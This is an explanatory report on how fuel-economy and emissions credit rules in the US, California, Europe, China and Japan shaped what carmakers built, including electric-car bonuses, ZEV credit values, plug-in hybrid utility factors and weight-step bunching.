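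Michalek had already allowed for this possibility, but the argument has to explain why early sales would lead to later ones that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The article in Resources suggests two possible reasons. Carmakers may learn from each other's designs, or early buyers may show everyone else that the cars are reliable. The size of these effects has to be measured, and the department offered only a prediction.

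### How many miles per gallon does an electric car get?

The fuel-economy programme works in miles per gallon, so it can't rate electric cars at zero grams. In 1980 Congress told the Department of Energy to work out a petrol equivalent. The department had to consider how efficiently the car uses electricity, how efficiently the country generates and transmits it, how scarce and valuable the fuels used to generate it are, and how people use electric cars.

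The department's early formula, from 1981, used the relative prices of different fuels. In 1994 it proposed a measure based on how fast the country was using up its reserves, but critics found faults in the calculation. The rule it adopted in 2000 avoided the problem by borrowing the 0.15 from the ethanol credit:

watt-hours per gallon = E × (1/0.15) × accessory factor × driving factor.

Here E is the amount of electricity that the department treated as equivalent to a gallon of petrol, 12,307 watt-hours. This is less than the roughly 33,700 watt-hours of heat in a gallon because power stations lose most of a fuel's energy when they turn it into electricity. The last two factors equal one for an ordinary electric car. Dividing E by 0.15 raises it to 82,049 watt-hours, and dividing that by the watt-hours the car uses per mile gives the car's rating.

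The sample calculation in the Department of Energy's *Petroleum-Equivalent Fuel Economy Calculation* (2026) uses a car that needs about 245 watt-hours per mile. The bonus raises that car's rating from 50 to 335 miles per gallon. The table gives its rating under each version of the formula.

| Version | Watt-hours per gallon | Rating of the sample car (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of 2000 | 82,049 | 335 |
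| Proposal of 2023, for model years 2027 to 2031 | 23,160 | 95 |
| Rule of 2024, for model year 2027 | 79,989 | 327 |
| Rule of 2024, for model year 2030 onwards | 28,996 | 118 |
| Rule of February 2026 | 12,307 | 50 |

The bonus makes an electric car's rating almost seven times as high, but the car's usefulness to its maker rises by much less. This is because American law averages fuel used per mile, and even an infinite rating would only bring the car's own fuel use down to zero. Suppose a maker's petrol cars average 30 miles per gallon and its whole fleet needs to average 31. Electric cars would have to make up 8% of its sales without the bonus and 3.5% with it.

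That is still a big difference, and in 2021 two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, asked the department to remove the bonus. They argued that a fairly small number of electric cars would guarantee compliance without much real improvement in the rest of the fleet (quoted in Schwab, *Feds kill rule that promoted EV production to meet mpg standards*). The department agreed in 2023 and proposed to drop the bonus. Carmakers lobbied against this, and in 2024 the department decided to phase the bonus out by 2030 instead.

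Thirteen states and a business group sued. To show that the rule harmed them, the states argued that inflated ratings let makers keep selling inefficient petrol vehicles, whose emissions would raise sea levels and erode the coasts of Florida, Mississippi and Texas. They also argued that the rule would put more electric cars on the road, and that these heavier cars would wear out roads faster. The court accepted both arguments. A bonus can have both effects at once, because it encourages makers to sell electric cars and loosens the standard for everything else they sell.

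The department objected that the bonus wouldn't change actual emissions, because the EPA had since issued stricter greenhouse-gas standards. This is a serious economic argument, since a bonus under the looser of two standards may have no effect. The court gave it little weight, partly because the EPA published those standards only after the states had sued.

In September 2025 the judges struck down the 2024 rule. Congress had written the 0.15 into the law for liquid and gaseous fuels and expressly left out electric cars, so the department had no authority to apply it to them. The judges also found that the department had changed another part of the formula without proper public notice.

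Striking down the phase-out revived the rule of 2000, which contained the same bonus in full. The department restored the old text on 8 January 2026, and Iowa sued again on 4 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Challenges Amended Electric Vehicle Fuel Economy Rule* (2026). On 19 February the department removed the bonus through an interim rule in the Federal Register (2026). In a letter to manufacturers, the EPA (2026) told them to use the new value of 12,307 from model year 2026.

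The new value is probably too low, which means that a formula that once greatly overstated the fuel economy of electric cars now understates it. The value relies on data available in 1999, and the department accepts that generation has become more efficient since then and that the mix of fuels has changed. In 2023 the department calculated a value of 20,136 watt-hours per gallon for the 2020 electricity grid, with no bonus, which is about 64% higher than the value now in force. It has promised a further revision.

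### The federal standards in late 2026

The EPA's greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles have been repealed, according to DieselNet's *US DOE reduces CAFE fuel economy values for electric vehicles*. The zero rating and multipliers applied only under those standards. NHTSA's fuel-economy programme is still in place.

NHTSA's new rule, in force since 30 November, lowers fuel economy standards for every model year from 2022 to 2031. The agency expects it to require an average of 34.9 miles per gallon in 2031. The previous rules would have required 50.4 according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards*, or 49.3 according to the National Law Review.

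NHTSA based the new targets only on what petrol and diesel vehicles, including hybrids without a plug, can achieve. It ignored electric cars and compliance credits, as it believes the law requires, according to AutoSpies. Makers can still count electric cars in their averages. Even without the bonus, the sample car's 50 miles per gallon is well above 34.9, so each one sold still gives its maker some room to sell less efficient vehicles.

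That room is worth little at present, because the fine has been $0 since 4 July 2025 and NHTSA has said that carmakers face no fines going back to model year 2022. Business Standard's *US scraps rule that granted electric vehicles higher fuel economy credits* (2026) reports that carmakers worry a future administration will bring the penalties back. Bringing them back would also restore the value of any credits carmakers can still use.

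The possibility that fines will return also helps explain the lawsuits over what experts in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* call "seemingly inconsequential standards with no penalties". Dow (2026) reported the first of these challenges on 2 October in *Environmental groups sue Trump for raising your fuel costs*, and the California-led coalition has brought its own. Neither suit has stopped the rule from taking effect.

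The government expects the new standards to cut compliance costs by about $1,289 per vehicle but add more than $1,600 to fuel costs over the vehicle's life. It projects that Americans will burn about 121 billion more gallons of petrol through 2050 than under the previous rules, although without fines, carmakers might not have met those rules either. Jenn and colleagues put the extra petrol use from the earlier incentives at 3 to 8 billion gallons in total. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that the level of the standard affects petrol use far more than the bonuses did.

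## What happens when a mandate sets a credit value for each technology?

The federal bonuses made electric cars one of several ways to meet a fuel-economy target, but in 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to sell them. Once regulators let other kinds of clean vehicle count toward the requirement, they had to set a credit value for each kind, and carmakers could plan their models around those values.

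The California Air Resources Board wanted to cut smog. A petrol car may leave the factory clean but pollute heavily later as its emission controls wear out, a problem that cars with no exhaust don't have. *California's Partial ZEV Credits and LEV II Program* (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, 2001) explains that finding and repairing the most polluting cars was expensive and politically difficult.

The original mandate required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of what each of the seven largest makers produced for California from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The California Air Resources Board named no technology but expected makers to use batteries, according to its *2003 Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2004). Batteries improved more slowly than the Board had hoped, and in 1996 it dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. In return, the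 makers agreed to put more than 1,800 battery cars on California's roads by 2000.

### Petrol cars that counted as a fifth of an electric one

In 1998 the Board began giving partial credits to cars with an exhaust. A petrol car could earn 0.2 credits if it met the strictest exhaust standard for 150,000 miles, let no fuel vapour escape and carried a 15-year warranty on its emission controls. From 2003, a maker selling 100,000 cars would need 10,000 credits. It would have to earn at least 4,000 from zero-emission cars, but could earn the other 6,000 by selling 30,000 of these petrol cars.

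The new route cut pollution. The strictest exhaust standard allowed less than a fifth as much smog-forming organic gas per mile as the next strictest, and makers were marketing an estimated 140,000 cars of this type in model year 2003. If the aim was cleaner air in the next few years, 30,000 very clean petrol cars may have been a good exchange for 6,000 electric ones. But the Board also wanted to bring zero-emission cars to market, and the petrol cars did little to make batteries cheaper.

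Petrol-electric hybrids earned larger partial credits. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, traced the hybrids then becoming popular, "the Toyota Prius in particular", to carmakers' attempts to comply with the mandate. The partial credits can't have prompted Toyota to develop the Prius, because it began selling the car in Japan in 1997, a year before California created them. The original threat of a 10% quota for electric cars might have contributed to that decision.

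### The rush to build low-speed vehicles

Neighbourhood electric vehicles look like golf carts and have a top speed of 25 miles per hour. They have no exhaust, so they met the legal definition of a zero-emission vehicle, and they cost far less to build than a full-size battery car. In 2001 the Board tried to encourage early sales by quadrupling the credits for zero-emission vehicles from model years 2001 and 2002, including the low-speed ones. It also announced that the credit for low-speed vehicles would fall to 0.625 for 2004 and 2005 and to 0.15 from 2006, because their use was so limited.

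One low-speed vehicle in 2002 could therefore earn a maker as many credits as 27 in 2006. The Board's officials said a 2002 model would earn the fourfold credit only if it was in use by the end of March 2003. DaimlerChrysler, which owned the low-speed brand GEM, and General Motors sued over that deadline.

California had about 1,000 low-speed vehicles in use in July 2002 (Los Angeles Times, *GM Jolts Electric Vehicle Market*). They included scores that Ford had donated to national parks. By June 2003, GEM alone had sold more than 10,000 in the state (Automotive Fleet, *DaimlerChrysler's GEM Neighborhood Electric Vehicles Pass the 10,000 Sales Mark in California*, 2003). Growth then slowed sharply. In December 2005 the state had 15,000 of the vehicles, of which 80%, or about 12,000, were GEMs (The Auto Channel, *New Survey in California Finds Owners Put Neighborhood Electric Vehicles to Good*,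 2005).

These counts are approximate and come from different sources, but GEM seems to have added most of its California fleet in the months around the deadline and only about 2,000 vehicles in the following two and a half years. Buyers' tastes are unlikely to have changed on that schedule, so the credit is the most likely explanation.

In the survey that The Auto Channel reported, owners had cut their own smog-forming emissions by a third by using the vehicles for short trips they would otherwise have made by car. But the Board had credited each early vehicle as four zero-emission cars.

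The credits outlasted the rush because makers could save them. If 10,000 vehicles earned the fourfold credit, makers gained 40,000 credits, which would have taken about 267,000 vehicles to earn at the 2006 rate. The Board had anticipated this and let saved credits cover only 75% of a maker's obligation in 2006 and 50% after that. Even so, by 2003 campaigners were warning of a "blackout", several years in which makers would not need to build any new zero-emission cars. Some wanted the Board to reduce the value of the saved credits, but it refused because makers had earned them in good faith under the rules of the time.

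### Forty credits for a fuel-cell car

General Motors and DaimlerChrysler had also challenged the mandate itself. Only the federal government may regulate fuel economy, but the 2001 version of California's rule gave hybrids more credit if they used less fuel. The state replied that carmakers did not have to build hybrids. In June 2002 a federal judge blocked enforcement for the 2003 and 2004 model years. He found that the other ways of complying cost so much more that carmakers had no real choice. A credit value can therefore work like a requirement if it makes one technology much cheaper than the rest.

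In 2003 the Board removed every reference to fuel economy from the rule, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuits. A hybrid's credit now depended on the voltage of its electrical system and the power of its motor. The Board argued that these features would help develop parts for future electric cars, but the lawsuits had still pushed it to reward particular hardware instead of fuel economy.

The table gives the credits for one vehicle under the 2003 rules.

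| Vehicle | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cell car | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Full-size battery car | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Small city battery car | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Low-speed neighbourhood vehicle | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Petrol hybrid with a powerful motor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Very clean petrol car | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A fuel-cell car makes its electricity on board from hydrogen, and its driver can refill the tank in minutes. The Board gave these cars 40 credits each and also let makers choose another way to comply. Under this option, the large makers would together build about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, divided among them by market share, and could cover the rest of their zero-emission obligation with hybrids. The total would rise to 2,500 for 2009 to 2011, 25,000 for 2012 to 2014 and 50,000 for 2015 to 2017.

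The Board had reasons for this choice. Its staff estimated that a full-size battery car cost about $17,000 more to make than a comparable petrol car, and that the gap would still be $7,000 to $9,000 if carmakers bought more than 100,000 battery packs a year. Fuel-cell cars cost even more, but carmakers believed they could eventually sell them at a profit and were already investing heavily in them.

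The largest makers had built about 4,400 battery cars by 2003. IEEE Spectrum reported that all of them except Toyota then gave up on the technology, and that they recalled and destroyed most of the cars. The settlement made this possible but wasn't the only cause. Before changing the rule, the Board had noted that high battery costs and the lawsuit had slowed or stopped makers' plans. Without the fuel-cell route, some makers might have used saved credits instead of building more battery cars.

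The makers were on schedule to build their 250 fuel-cell cars, but not the thousands that were supposed to follow. An expert review for the California Air Resources Board in 2007 found that fuel cells cost 20 times as much as combustion engines and lasted as little as three years. The makers offered between a tenth and a fifth of the cars they had promised through 2014. The Board's *2008 Amendments to the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulations* cut the minimum number of zero-emission cars for 2012 to 2014 from the 25,000 planned in 2003 to 7,500. Makers could cover the rest with plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains.

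Campaign groups sent the Board a list of nine loopholes in the 2008 draft. In response, the Board cut a planned multiplier for plug-in hybrids from 3 to 1.25, because a plug-in hybrid could otherwise have earned more credit than a car with no engine. In 2012 the Board found that its test of electric range might favour plug-in hybrids whose batteries were too weak for hard acceleration without the engine, so it switched to a measure that gave those cars less credit.

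### Credits for swapping batteries

The Board had defined the 40-credit class by performance. A car qualified if it could travel 100 miles and refill in ten minutes, and officials assumed only fuel-cell cars could. Then a Californian start-up, Phoenix Motorcars, found a battery that could recharge in ten minutes, fitted it to a pickup truck and applied for the credits. Tesla's technology chief, J.B. Straubel, told IEEE Spectrum that the idea was impractical because so few places could supply enough power. He called it a loophole that the Board could close "at the stroke of a pen".

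A few years later Tesla itself was earning credits for fast refuelling. It had designed the Model S so that a machine could swap the empty battery for a full one in 90 seconds. Under the California Air Resources Board's values for 2015 to 2017, a battery car with a 300-mile range earned nine credits if it could refuel quickly and four if it couldn't. The ability to swap batteries was therefore worth five of the nine credits.

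Tesla sold only electric cars, so it needed few of these credits and sold the rest to other makers. Between October 2012 and September 2013, it supplied 95% of the transferred credits from fully zero-emission vehicles, and Chrysler, General Motors and Honda took most of them (California Air Resources Board, 2020). According to Green Car Reports, Tesla would have made a loss rather than a profit in early 2013 without such credits.

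The California Air Resources Board's *2013 Minor Modifications to the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation* (2013) proposed to stop counting battery swaps as fast refuelling. The Board's staff pointed out that nobody had shown publicly that any of the credited cars had ever swapped a battery. Tesla objected that its cars already met the technical requirements and that it needed time to build the swap stations. It also complained that the proposal favoured one zero-emission technology over another, since fuel-cell cars would keep their nine credits.

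The Board decided to keep the credit but make it depend on use. The first draft measured use in miles, so if drivers of a model did 10% of their miles on swapped batteries, the maker would get the extra credit for 10% of those cars. Tesla argued that this would penalise it for building ordinary charging stations, because every mile driven on a normal charge would reduce the swapped share. It also said that tracing the miles for each car would take a lot of work.

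The California Air Resources Board's *Public Hearing to Consider Minor Modifications to the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation* explains that the final rule counted swaps instead. Each swap qualified one car for the extra credit, and a single car could contribute up to 25 swaps in its first year. If 400 cars each swapped 25 times, a maker could claim the extra credit for 10,000 cars. Tesla had suggested that 500 swaps should be enough to qualify a fleet of 10,000, but the Board refused because most of those cars might never use the feature.

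Some members of the California Air Resources Board thought even the final rule was too generous, because a few cars that swapped batteries often could qualify a fleet in which the other cars never did. The Board's *Proposed 2015 Modifications to the Zero Emission Vehicle Regulation* (2015) would have let each car count only one swap, starting with model year 2017. But the Board withdrew the proposal in December 2015, according to its *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*.

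### How longer range reduced the number of cars

From model year 2018 the Board dropped the fast-refuelling classes and gave battery and fuel-cell cars credit for range alone. The formula, from DieselNet's *USA*, is

credits = 0.01 × range in miles + 0.5, up to a maximum of 4.

The range comes from a laboratory test of city driving, and a car needs at least 50 miles of range to earn credits under the formula. In 2025 a large maker owed credits equal to 22% of its sales. The table shows how many electric cars per 100 sold it would have needed to cover the full amount.

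| Test range (miles) | Credits per car | Electric cars needed per 100 sold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 22.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 350 or more | 4.0 | 5.5 |

So a maker could meet a headline requirement of 22% with one in every 18 cars it sold. Makers could also meet part of the requirement with plug-in hybrids, which earned much less credit each. The Board expected the two kinds of car together to reach 15.4% of sales in 2025.

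The formula also determined how much extra range was worth to a maker. Suppose a maker owes 7,000 credits and loses $5,000 on every electric car. It could sell 2,800 cars with a 200-mile range, at a total loss of $14 million. It could instead sell 2,000 cars with a 300-mile range, and its total loss would be the same if it lost $7,000 on each. The maker will therefore add 100 miles of range if the bigger battery costs up to $2,000 more than buyers will pay for it. Range beyond 350 miles earns no extra credit, so the maker has to recover its cost from buyers.

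Whether these credit values served the mandate's purpose depends on how people drive. A 250-mile car earned as many credits as two 100-mile cars. If the owner of the long-range car uses it for every journey, while the other two owners keep a petrol car for longer trips, the credits may be about right. If all three electric cars cover the same distance, the long-range car replaces only half as much petrol driving as the other two combined.

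In 2024 electric sales reached about a quarter of California's new-car market, well above the share the Board expected the rule to require in 2025, so the mandate probably wasn't determining the overall level of electric sales by then. Makers with few electric models could still fall short and have to buy credits.

The California Air Resources Board largely dropped credit values for 2026 onwards. Its newer rules count cars instead, and qualifying cars must make up 35% of sales in 2026 and 100% from 2035. A zero-emission car needs a range of at least 200 miles to qualify, and plug-in hybrids can meet no more than a fifth of the requirement. In 2025 the federal government acted to revoke the permission California needs to enforce these rules. The Board calls that action illegal but has also begun work on new standards.

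### Europe's assumption about plug-in hybrids

The European Union favoured electric cars in how it calculated each carmaker's fleet-average emissions, but never required makers to sell a particular share of them. Regulators counted each car that emitted less than 50 grams of CO2 per kilometre as 3.5 cars in 2012 and 2013, then reduced the multiplier to one by 2016. They brought back a smaller multiplier from 2020 to 2022 and limited its total benefit to 7.5 grams per kilometre for each maker. Since 2025, a maker has been able to earn a target up to 5% looser if enough of the cars it sells emit less than 50 grams per kilometre.

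Plug-in hybrids could get below that line because of how regulators calculate their emissions. A laboratory can measure a plug-in hybrid's emissions with the engine running and its range on the battery, but not how often the owner will charge it. Regulators therefore assume a share of electric driving, called the utility factor, which rises with the car's electric range. For a car with an electric range of 60 km, the assumed share used to be about 80%, so if it emitted 150 grams per kilometre on its engine, its official figure was about 30.

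Since 2021 new cars in Europe have carried meters that record how much fuel they burn. The European Commission published the first results in March 2024. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted about 3.5 times their official figure on the road, while ordinary petrol cars exceeded theirs by about 24%. Transport & Environment (2025), a campaign group, found an even larger gap in official data for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023. These cars emitted about 135 grams per kilometre, compared with an official figure of 28. Their owners did about 27% of their driving on electricity, whereas regulators had assumed 84%.

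Drivers of plug-in hybrids have different reasons to charge them. A study by Plötz and colleagues (2022) for the ICCT and the research institute Fraunhofer ISI estimated that private owners in Europe did a little under half of their driving on electricity, and company-car drivers only 11 to 15%. An employee whose firm pays for petrol but not for electricity at home can save money by never plugging in.

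This resembles the American ethanol credit, which also rested on a guess about what owners would put in their cars. But regulators can use measurements to correct the European guess, and a 2023 regulation has started to do so by lowering the assumed share in two steps. For a car with a 60 km range, the first step cuts the share to about 50%, and applied to new models from January 2025 and to all new cars from January 2026. The second step, scheduled for new models from 2027 and all new cars from 2028, cuts it to about 30%. The example car's official figure rises from 30 grams to about 76, and then to about 105.

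A maker can recover some of what it loses by fitting a bigger battery. Under the first step, regulators assume that a car with an electric range of 100 km runs on electricity about two-thirds of the time. That may be reasonable on average, since drivers with more range can drive more on electricity. But the maker gets the same official figure however often its customers charge their cars.

The fuel data show that the official figures were badly wrong. They are weaker evidence that the rule caused carmakers to build plug-in hybrids, because several governments also gave these cars large tax breaks, especially as company cars. Sales grew quickly in 2020, when the EU's tighter limit and new multiplier took effect, but some countries also raised their subsidies that year.

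### China's shrinking credits

China's dual-credit policy, adopted in 2017, gives each maker one account for the average fuel consumption of its fleet and another for credits from "new-energy vehicles", which are battery cars, plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell cars. A maker needed new-energy credits equal to 10% of its output of conventional cars in 2019 and 12% in 2020. It could use surplus new-energy credits to cover a shortfall in the fuel account, but not the other way round.

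Electric cars helped carmakers in both accounts. In the fuel account, regulators counted each battery car more than once and as using no fuel. In the other account, a battery car's credits depended on its range, much as in California. The government has revised these credit values twice. In the table, R is the range in kilometres, and the credits exclude adjustments for efficiency and battery quality.

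| Years | Battery car | Maximum | Plug-in hybrid | Credits for a 300 km battery car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2020 | 0.012 × R + 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 0.0056 × R + 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 0.0034 × R + 0.2 | 2.3 | 1 | 1.2 |

As it cut the credits, the government raised the required percentage to 18% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. In 2020 a maker could meet the requirement with about three 300 km cars for every 100 conventional ones it built. By 2025 it needed about 31. Its obligation had risen more than tenfold, although the official percentage had only roughly tripled.

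The first formula gave makers no extra credit for range beyond 350 km, but it gave some credit even for very short-range cars. The best known of these is the Hongguang Mini, a tiny four-seater that SAIC-GM-Wuling launched in 2020 for less than 30,000 yuan. The basic version had a range of 120 km, which was too short for the national purchase subsidy but enough to earn credits. Under the first formula, each car earned about 2.2 credits, nearly half the maximum for any battery car. From 2021 it earned about 1.1, a third as much as a car with a 500 km range. The maker and its partners could use the credits to offset their petrol cars, which made it easier to sell the Mini at a low price. The Mini was also cheap and useful, and buyers might have wanted it even without the credits.

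The effect of China's credit policy is difficult to isolate. The government applied the policy to all sizeable makers at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. During the same years, the government also subsidised buyers, some large cities made it much easier to register an electric car than a petrol one, and batteries became far cheaper. In 2023 the government created a reserve to take surplus credits off the market, which suggests that makers were earning more credits than they needed to comply.

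The closest careful study, *Attribute-Based Subsidies and Market Power* (Barwick, Kwon and Li, 2024), looks at China's purchase subsidies, which also depended on a car's attributes. It uses an estimated model of the country's car market to compare subsidy designs. It finds that subsidies tied to attributes led makers to offer better electric cars than a flat payment per car would have, with a modest increase in environmental harm. This supports rewarding range in some form, but the study doesn't measure how much the credit policy changed what makers built.

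### Why the credit values kept changing

In all three places, regulators set credit values before they knew what the technologies would cost or how people would use them, and had to revise the values later. The revisions also caused problems. When California announced in advance that it would cut the credit for low-speed vehicles, makers hurried to build them while the credit was still high, and the state then had to honour the saved credits for years. Repeated changes also hurt firms that had invested based on the old values. IEEE Spectrum reported that the rollbacks of the 1990s did this to several electric-car start-ups.

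Too much credit per car let makers in California and China comply with fewer electric cars. The plug-in hybrids that makers sold in Europe emitted far more than regulators had assumed, and their low official figures allowed the rest of the fleet to emit more. China corrected its values most easily, partly because electric sales were growing so fast that makers could absorb the cuts. Europe has the best measurements of how the favoured cars performed on the road. The clearest sign that makers responded to a credit value comes from California, where sales of low-speed vehicles rose before the deadline and slowed after it.

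## What happens at the edge of an exempt class or a weight step?

The sales figures for California's low-speed vehicles are rough, and nobody knows how many of these vehicles makers would have built without the fourfold credit. Japan's weight steps allow a more precise test. If makers add weight to reach a step, an unusually large number of cars should weigh exactly what the step requires, a pattern economists call bunching.

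### Counting the cars at each step

Ito and Sallee looked for bunching in official data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The data list about 1,100 to 1,700 versions each year, counting each combination of model, engine and gearbox separately, and record weights to the nearest 10 kg.

Ito and Sallee first counted the versions at each weight and drew a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the weights where a step begins. The curve estimates how many versions would have been at each step if the steps had given makers no reason to add weight. Any extra versions at a step must have come from other weights, so they then raised the curve just below the step until its total matched the actual count.

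At 1,520 kg, for example, the requirement fell from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre. The curve predicts about 104 versions at that weight from 2001 to 2008, but makers sold about 389. The 285 extra versions had gained an average of 115 kg. The table gives the results for every step in that period, excluding very small "kei" cars, which Ito and Sallee analysed separately.

| Step (kg) | Requirement below and above the step (km per litre) | Versions at the step, relative to the curve | Average weight added (kg) |
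|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 18.8 and 17.9 | 2.1 times | 52 |
| 1,020 | 17.9 and 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16.0 and 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13.0 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 |
| 2,270 | 7.8 and 6.4 | 2.5 times | 138 |

The ratio at 2,020 kg looks large because the curve predicts only about 17 versions there. Makers added more than twice as many extra versions at 1,520 kg as at 2,020 kg.

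In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with narrower steps, mostly at different weights, and the clusters in vehicle weight moved to the new steps. A cluster at a single weight could have another cause, such as several models sharing the same body, but it is hard to think of anything except the rule that would have caused this shift.

Makers had added weight to about 10% of the versions on sale, by an average of 110 kg, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) gives the same two figures for the version of the study published in an economics journal that year. The figures are probably underestimates, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car had moved up more than one weight step, and some seem to have moved up two.

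Even so, the steps explain little of the general increase in the weight of Japanese cars. The average version on sale became 236 kg heavier between 2001 and 2013, rising from 1,241 kg to 1,477 kg. Adding 110 kg to a tenth of the versions raises the average by only 11 kg, and the standards already had steps in 2001. Bunching is very good evidence that makers redesigned particular cars to suit the rule, but a change that affects cars at every weight equally wouldn't show up as bunching.

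### What the extra weight cost

Heavier cars protect the people inside them but are more dangerous to everyone else. In a September 2014 working paper, Ito and Sallee roughly estimated the cost of this danger. They used an estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises a car's chance of being involved in a death over its lifetime by 0.09 percentage points. For an extra 110 kg (242 pounds), the increase is about 0.02 percentage points. Valuing a life at $9.3 million, they put the cost at $2,026 for each car that a maker had made heavier.

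Japanese buyers bought about five million new cars a year, so if a tenth of them were heavier because of the rule, the total harm to other people was about $1 billion a year, including roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. The total is sensitive to the inputs, and Ito and Sallee had put it at $686 million in a draft from February of the same year. Both figures cover only the danger to other people, not the extra fuel or the added weight's cost to makers and buyers.

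To estimate those private costs, Ito and Sallee used a subsidy Japan introduced in 2009. Buyers got about $1,000 towards a car if that model met the new standard for its weight. A maker could qualify a model by improving its fuel economy, moving it to a heavier class with a lower requirement, or both. Ito and Sallee matched 675 versions sold in both 2008 and 2012 and compared the changes makers chose with the ones they could have made.

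Most of the ordinary cars that qualified became more efficient and heavier. The kei cars, which have engines smaller than 0.66 litres, mostly became more efficient and slightly lighter. The requirement hardly changed with weight among cars that small, so their makers had little to gain from adding weight. Kei-car buyers may also care more about fuel economy, which would explain part of the difference.

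Ito and Sallee used these choices to estimate how much value a maker and its customers lose when a car's weight and fuel economy differ from what they would have preferred. They then simulated three standards that each cut average fuel consumption by 0.76 litres per 100 km, about a tenth.

| Standard | Cost per car | Part of the cost due to added weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based, every car must comply | $1,843 | $524 |
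| Flat, every car must comply | $3,590 | $0 |
| Flat, with credit trading | $731 | $0 |

As the theory predicts, a weight-based target costs less than a flat target when makers can't trade credits, but a flat target with trading costs even less.

A second estimate, which accounted for the fleet-average rules also in force, roughly doubled all the dollar figures but did not change their order. In these drafts, the weight-based standard costs two and a half to three times as much as the flat standard with trading. The gap is smaller in the published article. High describes the weight-based standard as twice as costly, and a University of Chicago summary says the flat standard would meet the target for less than half the cost.

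The order of the simulation's results is more reliable than the amounts. The simulation assumes that buyers' tastes didn't change between 2008 and 2012, makers kept the same profit margins, and no models entered or left the market. It also requires each car to meet the weight-based standard, whereas Japanese makers only have to meet their targets on average. Ito and Sallee chose this set-up to show the advantages of a weight-based standard most clearly, so the case for such a standard is weaker where makers can average across a fleet.

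When the article came out, Ito argued that the United States could easily drop size-based targets because it already had credit trading. That argument is weaker now that regulators have barred carmakers from trading credits they earn from model year 2028 onwards.

### American cars: steps and slopes

Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers adjust cars to reach the steps in the Gas Guzzler Tax and fuel-economy labels, as they did with the weight steps in Japan. The result is less harmful because the American steps are based on fuel economy itself. A maker that improves a car slightly to escape a tax band saves a little fuel, while a Japanese maker that added weight to reach a step made its car burn more. But the American steps give a maker no reason to improve a car further once it qualifies.

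The main American fuel-economy targets vary smoothly with footprint, without steps. In 2012 the target was 36.2 miles per gallon for a Honda Fit (about 40 square feet) and 29.4 for a Chrysler 300 (about 53 square feet), so each extra square foot lowered the target by about half a mile per gallon. Such a smooth slope gives no reason to expect cars to cluster at a particular size.

Researchers have had to predict the response instead. Whitefoot and Skerlos did this with an engineering and economic model. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, they estimated that the rule would increase vehicle size by 2% to 32%, and that the incentive to enlarge vehicles was stronger for light trucks than for cars.

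The range is wide, presumably because the result depends on how much buyers value size, which a model of this kind can't determine by itself. An effect at the low end would be hard to notice in sales data, while one at the high end would enlarge a car with the Fit's footprint to almost that of the Chrysler. The simulation gives good reason to expect some growth, but much weaker reason to attribute any particular share of the growth on American roads to the rule. The Japanese results don't help much with this either, because they concern weight.

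### When a car counts as a truck

American fuel-economy rules also have a sharp boundary between passenger cars and light trucks. Light trucks include pickups, vans and, for many years now, sport utility vehicles (SUVs) with four-wheel drive and enough ground clearance for rough tracks. The same small SUV could therefore count as a truck if it had four-wheel drive and as a car if it didn't.

The difference in treatment is large. The expected averages for 2031 are 40.2 miles per gallon for cars and 26.4 for light trucks, so an SUV that gets 30 lowers the average of its maker's car fleet but raises the average of its truck fleet. The two fleets also have separate targets, so the overall requirement falls as more people buy trucks. If trucks make up 36% of sales, the two averages combine to 33.8 miles per gallon. If trucks make up 52%, the combined figure is 31.6, and new vehicles can burn 7%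 more fuel per mile even though every maker complies.

According to the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, light trucks and SUVs made up 52% of the American market in 2018, compared with a projected 36%. Vehicles also got larger, though regulators had expected them to shrink. Partly for these reasons, the standards saved over a third less fuel than projected. The Institute argues that separate standards for cars and light trucks encourage manufacturers to sell SUVs and pickups instead of cars, and it recommends abolishing the distinction.

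The argument makes economic sense, but the rise in sales doesn't prove it. The missing 16 percentage points are the gap between a forecast and what happened, and a forecast can be wrong for many reasons. Petrol prices fell steeply in late 2014, which made large vehicles cheaper to run. Many buyers like the high seats and the space. Makers may also earn more on SUVs, although Ito and Sallee point out that fuel-economy rules could have contributed to the higher profits on heavy vehicles.

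*Fuel Prices, New Vehicle Fuel Economy, and Implications for Attribute-Based Standards* (2016), a paper from Resources for the Future, explains that cheaper petrol leads people to buy larger vehicles, which face lower fuel economy requirements. Under a single flat standard, makers would have had to offset that shift by raising the price of SUVs or improving their engines. Because trucks and larger vehicles had lower targets, makers had to offset much less of it. The class boundary may therefore have allowed the SUV boom to go further, even if cheap petrol started it.

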